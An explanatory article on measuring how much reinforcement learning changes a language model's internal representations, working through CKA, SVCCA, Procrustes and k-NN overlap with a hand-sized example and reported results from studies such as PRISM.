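# Comparing base models with their reinforcement-learned versions by CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes similarity

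## What is being compared when a base model is set beside its RL-trained version?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers train in stages and usually save a checkpoint after each one, so anyone with the checkpoints from before and after a stage can compare the two models.

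Since 2025 several groups have compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage behind most recent "reasoning" models. They run the same text through both versions, record the activations inside each layer, and compute an index of how similar the two sets are. The usual indices are centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and orthogonal Procrustes. The scores tend to be close to the top of the scale, and some researchers conclude that RL leaves a model's internal organisation almost unchanged.

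### The stages before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, in which the model only predicts the next token of ordinary documents. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning included to prepare the model for later stages. The team then trains the model on long documents in a shorter run and releases the result as "Base".

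Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the examples for the Olmo 3 "Think" models were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on another model's output is called distillation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning comes last. Each stage normally starts from the final weights of the one before, as in the settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists for a run of the older OLMo 2.

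A comparison between a base model and a finished reasoning model therefore measures the combined effect of all the training steps between them. Isolating the effect of RL requires either the checkpoint that RL started from or a model that skipped the intermediate steps. Ettinger and colleagues provide models of the second kind, called RL-Zero, which go straight from Base to RL. However, their "Base" already includes mid-training.

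Studies also use "base" differently. In *PRISM*, an IBM Research study, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-train publicly released base models on roughly 27 billion more tokens and treat the result as a separate checkpoint. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "base" for whatever model RL began from. In their main example, that is a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so "starting checkpoint" is a safer name for it. They also examine pairs in which RL began from an ordinary base model. A finding that RL barely changed a model is weaker if the model could already reason step by step than if it had only been pretrained.

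### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

SFT uses training text that exists in advance, while in RL the model generates the text it is trained on. The model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a checker, such as a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs submitted code against tests.

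A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the current model samples a group of attempts, 16 in the runs of Runwal and colleagues. The checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm standardises that reward within the group:

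$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Runwal and colleagues chose many of their maths prompts so that one of their mid-trained models succeeded in exactly one of 16 attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the correct attempt gets an advantage $A$ of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and slightly lowers the probability of the tokens in the failures. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the rewards are identical, so the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the update.

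Two further terms limit how much training changes the model's outputs. One clips the update, so that no single step can gain from changing a token's probability by too large a factor. The other is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Neither term refers to the model's internal activations. GRPO adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, so, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out, nothing in the method guarantees that a meaningful direction in the model's activation space will stay the same after training.

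### Hidden states and the representation matrix

Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer adds to that vector through two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part (often called the MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which compares a model before and after GRPO training on tool-use tasks, records the hidden state at the end of each layer.

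A hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter model typically has a few thousand components, and one such vector alone is not very informative. Researchers therefore collect many of them in a representation matrix, with one row per input ($n$ rows) and one column per activation dimension ($d$ columns). Each layer has its own matrix. Building this matrix for both checkpoints from the same inputs in the same order gives a pair, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows correspond one to one.

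Studies differ on what counts as a row. Runwal and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt (mean pooling), so each prompt supplies one row. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 different models with one another, keeps only the last token of the input, the position from which a model computes the first word of its answer. Chan and colleagues treat every token position as a row to avoid losing information. With mean pooling, if RL alters the hidden states of three tokens in a prompt of 300, the average moves by only a hundredth of the typical change at those three. But a token-level matrix drawn from a few long texts has many rows that are far from independent.

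### One comparison from start to finish

*PRISM* follows a typical procedure. Runwal and colleagues took 200 prompts from each of three sources, which were Wikipedia, the web-text corpus C4, and the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. They fed the same prompts, one at a time, to the base, mid-trained and RL-trained checkpoints of a model, without having the checkpoints generate any text. For each source, they averaged the hidden states over tokens at every layer, which gave one 200-row matrix per checkpoint, and computed CKA for each pair of checkpoints. CKA compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in one model with the pattern in the other, and it equals 1 when the two patterns match up to a uniform rescaling. To check how much the result depended on the choice of prompts, they repeated the calculation on 20 random subsets of 100 prompts.

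Papers usually plot the score against layer number. The curve shows how similarity changes with depth, which an average over layers would hide. When Runwal and colleagues compared IBM's Granite-3.3 before and after *mid-training*, the sharpest drop came at the last layer, where CKA on the maths prompts fell to about 0.63. The GRPO curves in *The Reasoning Trap* decline gradually with depth, which fits a small drift that each layer passes on to the next.

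Chan and colleagues use the other common display, a heatmap. They compare every layer of the starting checkpoint with every layer of the trained model and colour a grid by the similarity scores, with the starting checkpoint's layers on the vertical axis and the trained model's on the horizontal. The curve over depth is the diagonal of this grid. The other cells would show if, say, layer 12 of the trained model resembled the starting checkpoint's layer 15 more than its layer 12, whereas the curve alone would show only a dip. A broad bright band around the diagonal is expected, since each layer adds only a little to the vector it receives and neighbouring layers of the same model look alike.

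Both models have to read the same text, or the rows would not correspond, so any reasoning in it has to come from another source. Chan and colleagues had a third model, Qwen3-32B, solve maths problems step by step, kept the solutions that a separate model judged correct, and ran the hardest subset through both members of each pair. Only 32 solutions in that subset passed the check, though each is long. This is a fair way to hold the input constant, but RL trains a model on its own writing, and the comparison leaves out the situations that the model reaches through that writing.

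### Why the answer would matter

If RL changes little inside a model, a trained assistant or reasoner may be a largely intact base model with a shallow change in behaviour. Much of what researchers have learned about the base model would then still apply, such as which directions in activation space track which concepts, or which simple classifiers (probes) can detect a property from the hidden states. Chan and colleagues lean towards this view, and describe RLVR as moving along paths within an "existing semantic landscape". They took up the question because they were puzzled by a result from building text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search. They had built these from RLVR-trained models and from the corresponding starting checkpoints, and the benchmark averages differed by less than 0.7 points in every RLVR pair.

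If RL changes a model a lot, what is known about the base model becomes a less reliable guide to the trained one. A probe fitted before training might still return numbers afterwards while tracking something else, and an audit of the base model would reveal less about the model that people use. The way GRPO works does not rule this out. Similarity scores help to show whether such a change has happened only if the change would have made them noticeably lower, and a high score alone cannot establish that.

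### Close in weights, close in activations, close in behaviour

Discussions of how much RL changes a model tend to mix three questions: whether the weights stay close, whether the activations stay close on the same text, and whether the model behaves in nearly the same way. In *PRISM*, Runwal and colleagues measured all three. For weights, they used the size of the change relative to the size of the original, $\|W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}\| / \|W_{\text{old}}\|$. For behaviour, they gave each checkpoint eight attempts at each of 200 held-out MATH500 problems and recorded the share of correct answers. The figures below compare the mid-trained checkpoint with the one after RL.

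| Model | Relative weight change | Lowest CKA at any layer, maths prompts | Correct answers, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | not measured | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 0.0003 | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% |

RL changed Granite's weights very little when measured by distance in weight space. Mid-training had moved them by 0.175, about 580 times as far as RL did. But this distance leaves out the direction of the change. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite on two data mixtures, one with science material and one without. The weights moved almost exactly the same distance (0.175 and 0.177), but the cosine similarity between the two updates was only 0.52. After the same maths-and-code RL, the model with science in its mid-training scored 52.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,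 and the other scored 35.5. Running RL directly on the Granite base model, with no mid-training, also changed the weights by a similar amount (0.0004), and that model finished about 37 points lower in maths.

The similarity of two models' weights does not determine the similarity of their activations either. Reordering the units inside a feed-forward block, along with their connections, produces a model whose weights look very different but whose hidden states at the end of each layer are identical. Conversely, a slight change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so small changes in weights can add up to a large difference in activations.

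The RL comparisons depend most on the step from activations to behaviour. A model turns its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, one token is sampled, and that token becomes part of the input for everything after it. Suppose, for illustration, that RL gives each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out differently. Over an answer of 2,000 tokens, about the length that the mid-trained Granite and Nemotron-H models write on these problems, the chance that the two answers differ somewhere is 86%. Nemotron-H gained 21 points of accuracy while its CKA never fell below 0.999 on the same kind of material. These results are equally compatible with a gain that needed almost no internal change and with CKA being insensitive to the change that produced the gain.

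## How do CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes turn activations into a score?

Each index takes the two representation matrices $X$ and $Y$ and returns a single number. Reducing thousands or millions of activations to one number discards nearly all the information in them, and the indices differ mainly in what they discard. An example small enough to work by hand shows this.

Suppose a layer has only two activation dimensions and researchers run four prompts through it. A hypothetical round of training then sets the second coordinate to zero:

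| Prompt | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, contains an error | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Code, no error | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| Prose, contains an error | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| Prose, no error | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

The first coordinate separates code from prose. The second encodes whether the prompt contains an error. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. Before training, a readout that uses only the second coordinate classifies all four prompts correctly. After training, the two code prompts have identical activations, and so do the two prose prompts, so no readout of this layer can detect errors better than chance.

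CKA, SVCCA and (in most uses) Procrustes first centre each column by subtracting its average over the inputs. Adding the same constant vector to every hidden state therefore doesn't change the score. The columns in the example already average zero, so centring doesn't change them.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment came into the study of neural networks through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted an index that could recognise the same layer in two networks that had started training from different random weights, a situation in which no column of $X$ has an obvious partner in $Y$. Their solution avoids matching columns altogether by working with similarities between inputs, in three steps:

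1. Centre the columns of $X$ and $Y$.
2. Compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the hidden states for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the two point the same way. Both matrices are $n \times n$, however many dimensions each model has.
3. Treat each matrix as one long list of $n^2$ numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

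The result lies between 0 and 1.

In the example, the first row of $K$ is (101, 99, −99, −101) and the first row of $L$ is (100, 100, −100, −100). Whether a prompt contains an error affects $K$ only through the gap between 101 and 99, and $L$ has no such gap. Over the full matrices, the products of matching entries sum to 160,000, and the squared entries sum to 160,016 for $K$ and 160,000 for $L$, so CKA is about 0.99995.

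An equivalent formula works with dimensions instead of inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For centred data, $Y^\top X$ holds the covariance of every dimension of one model with every dimension of the other, up to a constant. This form is cheaper when each token supplies a row and $n$ runs into the tens of thousands. It also makes the example's score easier to understand. The matrix $X^\top X$ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while $Y^\top Y$ and $Y^\top X$ have 400 and 0. Therefore

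$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\times 400} = \frac{400}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

The coordinate that training erased had a hundredth of the variance of the other one. CKA squares those variances before adding them up, so the erased coordinate has a weight of 16 in the score and the other has a weight of 160,000. Kornblith and colleagues derive the general rule that CKA weights each pairing of a principal direction in one model with a principal direction in the other by the product of their variances. A matrix's principal directions are the directions along which its rows vary most, in descending order.

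*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* favors giving more weight to directions of large variance. It plots the two largest principal components of an image classifier's activations for two different random starts, and the plots look alike, which suggests that training reliably produces the large components. Gradient descent also learns first along directions of large variance, at least in simple linear models. These are reasons to trust large directions when comparing separate training runs, but they don't show that a model makes no use of small ones.

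The "kernel" in CKA is the function that measures similarity between two inputs. Linear CKA uses the dot product, while a common alternative, the RBF kernel, uses a similarity that decays with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most of their experiments. Studies with few inputs and many dimensions sometimes use a debiased estimator, because the plain formula tends to score too high in that setting.

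### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues argued for CKA with a test. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network (a type of image model) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting each copy from different random weights. For every layer of one copy, they checked whether the layer at the same depth in another copy received the highest similarity score, as it should with a sound index.

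Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Two versions of SVCCA scored 9.9% and 15.1%, and two versions of plain canonical correlation analysis scored 1.4% and 10.6%, which is close to or no better than guessing. Linear regression from one layer to the other scored 45.4%. Much of CKA's reputation comes from this comparison.

The advantage is much smaller in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten small translation models, using the hidden states for 75,804 tokens. Each model's encoder had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be correct about 8% of the time, and every index did far better. The best index depended on where in the sublayer they took the activations. Just after each sublayer's output is added to the token's running vector, the point closest to what studies of RL record, linear CKA was correct 73.6% of the time. SVCCA scored 75.9% or 84.7%, depending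 on the averaging, and one version of plain canonical correlation analysis scored 95.2%.

Layers at different depths of a network compute quite different things, so telling them apart is a coarse test. An index can do it perfectly and still give 0.99995 in the four-prompt example. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the agreement between their image networks was concentrated in the largest principal directions. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class of photograph.

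### CCA and SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) appeared two years before CKA was used on neural networks. It was designed to compare layers across different networks and across different moments in the training of one network. It describes a neuron by its responses to all $n$ inputs, which form one column of the representation matrix. A layer is then the set of all weighted sums of its neurons. On this view, it does not matter which neuron carries a piece of information, as long as some weighted sum recovers it.

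Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method, puts this into numbers. It looks for one set of weights $a$ on the columns of $X$ and another set $b$ on the columns of $Y$, chosen to make $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the pair it already has, and so on until the smaller matrix has no directions left. The usual summary is the mean:

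$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

where $p$ is the number of dimensions in the smaller representation.

Because CCA may choose any weights, its score does not change if someone applies an invertible linear map to either model's activations, which means stretching, squeezing, shearing or rotating them in a reversible way. Raghu and colleagues considered this an advantage because the next layer starts with a linear step that could undo any such map, leaving the network's output unchanged.

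Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to similarity indexes that, like CCA, are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. First, training is sensitive to the scale of activations, so an index that ignores scale misses a real difference. Second, they prove that such an index gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs and linearly independent rows. This matters for language models because, with 200 prompts and a few thousand dimensions, CCA has enough freedom to find perfect correlations between two unrelated models.

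In the example, CCA gives $\rho_1 = 1$ because the code-or-prose coordinate is the same before and after training. The other correlation is undefined because nothing in $Y$ corresponds to the erased coordinate; counting that correlation as zero gives a mean of 0.5. CCA weights all directions equally, whatever their variance, so losing one of two directions halves the score. But if training had shrunk the second coordinate to ±0.1 instead of to zero, the map would be invertible and CCA would return exactly 1.

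Raghu and colleagues use three hypothetical layers to show that plain CCA has trouble with unimportant directions. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A describes B well but not C.

Their remedy was to clean the data first. Singular value decomposition is a procedure that finds a matrix's principal directions and the amount of variation along each. SVCCA uses it as follows:

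1. For each model separately, find the principal directions and keep only as many of the largest as it takes to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on what remains.
3. Average the correlations, dividing by the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept.

SVCCA therefore treats directions with little variance as noise, and Raghu and colleagues had some evidence for this. In a layer of 512 neurons in a CIFAR-10 network, the 25 most important SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. They also used SVCCA to track networks during training and found that layers near the input settled into their final form first. This led them to a training method that saves computation by no longer updating the early layers after a certain point. However, sorting photographs into ten classes needs few directions, and a language model has to represent far more information.

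In the example, the first coordinate accounts for 400 of the 404 units of variance before training, or 99.01%, which is just above the threshold. SVCCA therefore drops the second coordinate, which held the fact, before comparing the models. One direction remains in each model, and the two are identical, so the score is 1.0.

A stricter threshold would not have helped. The appendix of Raghu and colleagues describes the cut-off slightly differently, as 99% of the sum of the singular values, which are the square roots of the variances used here. The starting checkpoint's singular values are 20 and 2. The larger is only 91% of the total, so SVCCA keeps both directions. But the trained model has only one direction left, and the averaging step divides by the smaller number of directions, so the score is again 1.0.

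### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis tries to lay one representation directly on top of the other. It allows any rotation or reflection of the activation space, which leaves all distances and angles between inputs as they were, and measures the gap that remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. The nuclear norm $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. The minimization has an exact solution, $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$.

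The Procrustes method was not designed for neural networks. Chan and colleagues, who also use it, trace it to a 1966 article in the journal *Psychometrika*. Kornblith and colleagues mention a later use that is closer to comparing activations, in which researchers rotated the word vectors of one language onto those of another to match translations.

The raw Procrustes distance depends on the overall size of the activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, follow the common practice of centring each matrix and dividing it by its Frobenius norm, so both have norm 1. The squared distance then runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Lower values mean greater similarity, the opposite of CKA.

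In the example no rotation helps, since the first coordinates already line up. Before scaling, the squared distance is $404 + 400 - 2 \times 400 = 4$, which is the four lost values of ±1, squared and added. After scaling both matrices to unit norm, it becomes

$$2 - \frac{2 \times 400}{\sqrt{404}\times\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.0099$$

This is small against a maximum of 2, but it shows the change more clearly than CKA did. Converting both scores to angles makes the comparison fairer. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes a version of Procrustes that reports the angle between the two representations after removing rotations, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) relates the cosine of that angle to the distance between the normalised matrices. Here the angle is about 5.7 degrees.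 CKA is also a cosine, and 0.99995 corresponds to about 0.57 degrees. The Procrustes angle is ten times larger because Procrustes compares typical sizes (2 against 20), while CKA compares variances (4 against 400). A direction with little variance therefore counts for more in Procrustes than in CKA, though still not for much.

The unsquared Procrustes distance has another advantage for a sequence of checkpoints, which is that it obeys the triangle inequality, as Khosla and Williams (2023) explain in *Soft Matching Distance*. Going from one representation to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If the distance from a base model to its mid-trained version is 0.30, and the distance from there to the RL version is 0.01, the distance from the base model to the RL version must lie between 0.29 and 0.31. CKA scores cannot be combined in this simple way.

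### k-NN overlap

The indices so far summarise the whole cloud of inputs at once. k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) overlap looks only at each input's immediate surroundings. For every input, find the $k$ others whose hidden states are closest to it in the first model, do the same in the second model, and see how many appear on both lists. Chan and colleagues measure closeness by the cosine between hidden states, and score each input by the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either:

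$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

Here $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists for input $i$. This score is lower than the share of neighbours that stay the same. If five of ten neighbours stay the same, the share is 0.5, but the two lists together contain 15 different inputs, so the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. Comparing figures between papers requires knowing which version each paper used.

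With only four prompts and $k=1$, k-NN overlap also does not detect the lost fact. The nearest neighbour of each code prompt is the other code prompt before and after training, so the score is 1. Suppose instead that each prompt has 50 variants, which differ only in a minor third coordinate with values between −0.1 and 0.1, and that $k=10$. Before training, all ten neighbours of a code prompt with an error are other code prompts with errors. After training, the error no longer separates the variants, and about five of the ten neighbours are code prompts without errors. The overlap falls to roughly 0.33, while CKA is still about 0.99995.

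A low score does not by itself mean that anything important has changed. Suppose training leaves the fact alone and reshuffles only the minor third coordinate. Each prompt then gets ten new neighbours from the 49 other variants of the same prompt. About two of them were on the old list, so the overlap is only about 0.1. This change destroys no useful information, yet it lowers the score more than erasing a fact did. k-NN overlap is very sensitive to small rearrangements, but it does not distinguish the ones that matter from the ones that don't.

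### Which changes leave the score the same

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying it to the activations leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the invariances of more than thirty indices. The table covers the indices discussed above and adds the same-coordinate correlation that Chan and colleagues also compute. This is the correlation between each column of $X$ and the same-numbered column of $Y$, averaged over all columns.

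| Index | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by uniform scaling? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the map leaves the retained directions spanning the same space |
| Procrustes distance, raw | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance, unit norm | Yes | Yes | No |
| k-NN overlap, cosine | Yes | Yes | No |
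| Same-coordinate correlation | No | Yes | No |

Rotation here includes reflection and reordering of the dimensions. Adding a constant vector to all hidden states doesn't change indices that include a centring step, but it can change which states are nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, so k-NN overlap depends on whether the researchers centred the data first.

Choosing an index's invariances means deciding which differences between representations count as real. Klabunde and colleagues require an index to be invariant to exactly those transformations that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Whether rotation is one of them depends on how the two models are related.

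### Why rotation is different when one model descends from the other

An index that compares networks trained from different random weights must be unaffected by at least some rotations of their activations. Nothing in training favors one unit over another for a given feature, so two equally good networks will usually have their units in a different order. Kornblith and colleagues argue more broadly that if the initial weights have no preferred direction, training a network with any fixed rotation applied to its activations produces the same range of outcomes as training it without one. An index sensitive to such differences would make nearly every pair of networks look dissimilar.

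Even here, the case for ignoring rotation is not conclusive. Khosla and Williams devised a distance that matches units across networks but does not allow rotations that blend them. They found that the response patterns of individual units recur across separately trained networks more often than expected by chance. An index that ignores rotation cannot detect this.

A model trained with RL began as a copy of its starting checkpoint, so each dimension initially had the same role in both models, and later layers applied the same weights to it. Klabunde and colleagues note that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when dimensions already line up with fixed axes. Their example is a set of word vectors in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

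In this situation, an index can miss a change that breaks an existing readout. If training rotates every activation vector in the four-prompt example by 10 degrees, all the information remains, but the second coordinates of the two code prompts become about 2.7 and 0.75. Both are positive, so the old readout predicts an error in both. It predicts no error in either prose prompt, and is right for two of the four prompts. A new readout fitted to the rotated activations would still classify all four correctly.

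| Measure | Second coordinate erased | All activations turned by 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CCA, lost direction counted as 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, unit norm | 0.0099 | 0 |
| k-NN overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance with no rotation allowed, unit norm | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| Same-coordinate correlation, lost direction counted as 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
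| Accuracy of the old readout | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a newly fitted readout | 50% | 100% |

Every index that ignores rotation gives the rotated activations a perfect score. This is appropriate for separately trained networks, since a readout from one would not be expected to work on the other. For a base model and its reinforcement-learned version, the perfect score hides a change that would break any probe carried over from the base model. The model's own later layers read the activations in the same way as a probe.

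A rotation of the hidden state makes no difference to the model only if the weights of the later layers change by a matching amount. Compensating for a one-degree rotation of every direction would require a relative change of about 0.017 in the weights that read the hidden state. The change that Runwal and colleagues measured after RL in Granite and Nemotron-H was more than fifty times smaller. In such a model, a rotation of any appreciable size would therefore reach the later layers uncorrected, so the comparison should count it.

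From the start, researchers have still used indices that ignore rotation to study single training runs. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, computed CKA between many pairs of points in training runs of up to 4,000 passes through the data. In some layers they found blocks of high similarity, with breaks around the time the network began to memorise mislabelled or unusual examples. CKA can therefore detect a large reorganisation within one run. But those networks started from random weights and changed a great deal, whereas RL starts from a model that has already learned most of what it will know.

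Chan and colleagues examine the Procrustes rotation $Q$ itself as well as the difference that remains after applying it. If each row of $Q$ has one large entry, each dimension in one model corresponds to a single dimension in the other, whereas spread-out entries mean that training has mixed the dimensions. For most of their RL pairs, the best $Q$ was close to a one-to-one matching, and the clearest drift appeared in a model that had undergone unusually long RL. Dimensions could still swap positions in a one-to-one matching, so they also need the correlation between the same coordinates in the two models. Together, the two measurements support the view that the axes of a model and its RL-trained descendant usually still correspond. Where they do, researchers can compare activations dimension by dimension without a rotation.

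## How similar does CKA find a model before and after reinforcement learning?

*PRISM* measures the effects of mid-training and RL separately, using a checkpoint that Runwal and colleagues saved between the two stages. Linear CKA between the checkpoints before and after RL was at least 0.9993 at every layer, for all three models and all three kinds of text. Across mid-training, it fell as low as 0.41. Other studies report lower scores after RL, and they disagree about which layers change.

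### The scores for each training step

Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1 are ordinary transformers. Nemotron-H is a hybrid that uses Mamba layers in place of most attention layers. Mamba layers carry information forward through the text in a running state. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer. A dash means the paper only plots a curve for that combination.

| Model | Training step | Wikipedia | C4 (web text) | GSM8K (maths) |
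|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Granite-3.3 | RL | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Mid-training | – | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | RL | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | – | – | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-H | RL | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |

The RL scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.0001 across the random subsets of prompts, so they don't depend on which 200 prompts Runwal and colleagues picked. But resampling cannot remove the upward bias of the plain CKA formula.

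CKA scores this close to 1 make the change look smaller than it is. CKA is a cosine, so it stays close to 1 while the angle is small. Nemotron-H's score of 0.9993 corresponds to an angle of about 2.1 degrees between the similarity matrices of the two models. The part of its new similarity matrix that isn't a rescaled copy of the old one is about 4% as large as the part that is, and a 10% difference would still score 0.995. The RL changes are small on this measure, but larger than the 0.07% that a score of 0.9993 might suggest.

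In all three models, CKA across the RL step was lowest on the maths prompts. The RL training included maths, so it may have changed how the models process maths more than how they process encyclopedia articles. But 200 school maths problems are probably more alike than 200 Wikipedia passages. Centring removes what the prompts have in common, so similar prompts leave less variation, and a shift of a given size then lowers CKA more. The scores alone can't separate these two explanations.

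### Where along the depth the models differ

The large dips in CKA all come from mid-training, and they occur at different layers in different models. Granite's lowest score is at its last layer, layer 40, on all three kinds of text. Nemotron-H dips to 0.41 at layer 48 of 52 on the maths prompts and recovers to about 0.75 by the final layer. LLaMA's lowest score is at layer 29, and it recovers to about 0.90 by the final layer.

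The dips also depend on the input text. CKA for Granite's last layer drops much further on maths prompts than on the other two sources. Nemotron-H's final layer scores about 0.75 on maths and 0.93 on Wikipedia. LLaMA's deepest dip came on web text instead, even though much of the mid-training data was mathematical. Runwal and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect what each model had already learned in pretraining, but they could not check this without access to the pretraining data. They attribute the drop in Granite's last layer to mid-training, which taught the model to write out long chains of reasoning on maths problems it used to answer briefly, and to that layer being the closest to the choice of the next word.

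The exact depth of these dips is uncertain because *PRISM* gives two sets of minimum scores for the same Granite comparison. The main text gives about 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.89 on C4, whereas an appendix gives 0.55 and 0.94. The RL scores stay above 0.998 at every layer in both the main text and the appendix.

Granite's base model and its final RL-trained version differ sharply at the last layer on maths prompts, but the intermediate checkpoint shows that mid-training had already caused nearly all of this difference. A researcher comparing only the base and final models could easily have credited RL with rebuilding the layers nearest the output.

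If CKA is computed only between the base and final models, the change from mid-training will be wrongly attributed to RL. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these angles obey the triangle inequality, although the scores themselves do not. At Granite's last layer on maths prompts, the angle was about 51 degrees across mid-training and at most 1.4 degrees across RL. The angle between the base and final models must therefore be between about 49.6 and 52.4 degrees, which puts their CKA between 0.61 and 0.65. Runwal and colleagues found that the base-to-final curve nearly coincides with the base-to-mid-trained curve, and they take this as confirmation that the representational change came from mid-training. But this result follows from the near-perfect CKA scores across the RL step, so it is not independent evidence.

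### How far the weights moved

In Nemotron-H, mid-training changed the weights about 370 times as much as RL did, compared with 580 times in Granite. RL changed about 5% of the parameters by more than 1% of their value. Most of the movement came in the first 200 to 400 of roughly 1,000 training steps.

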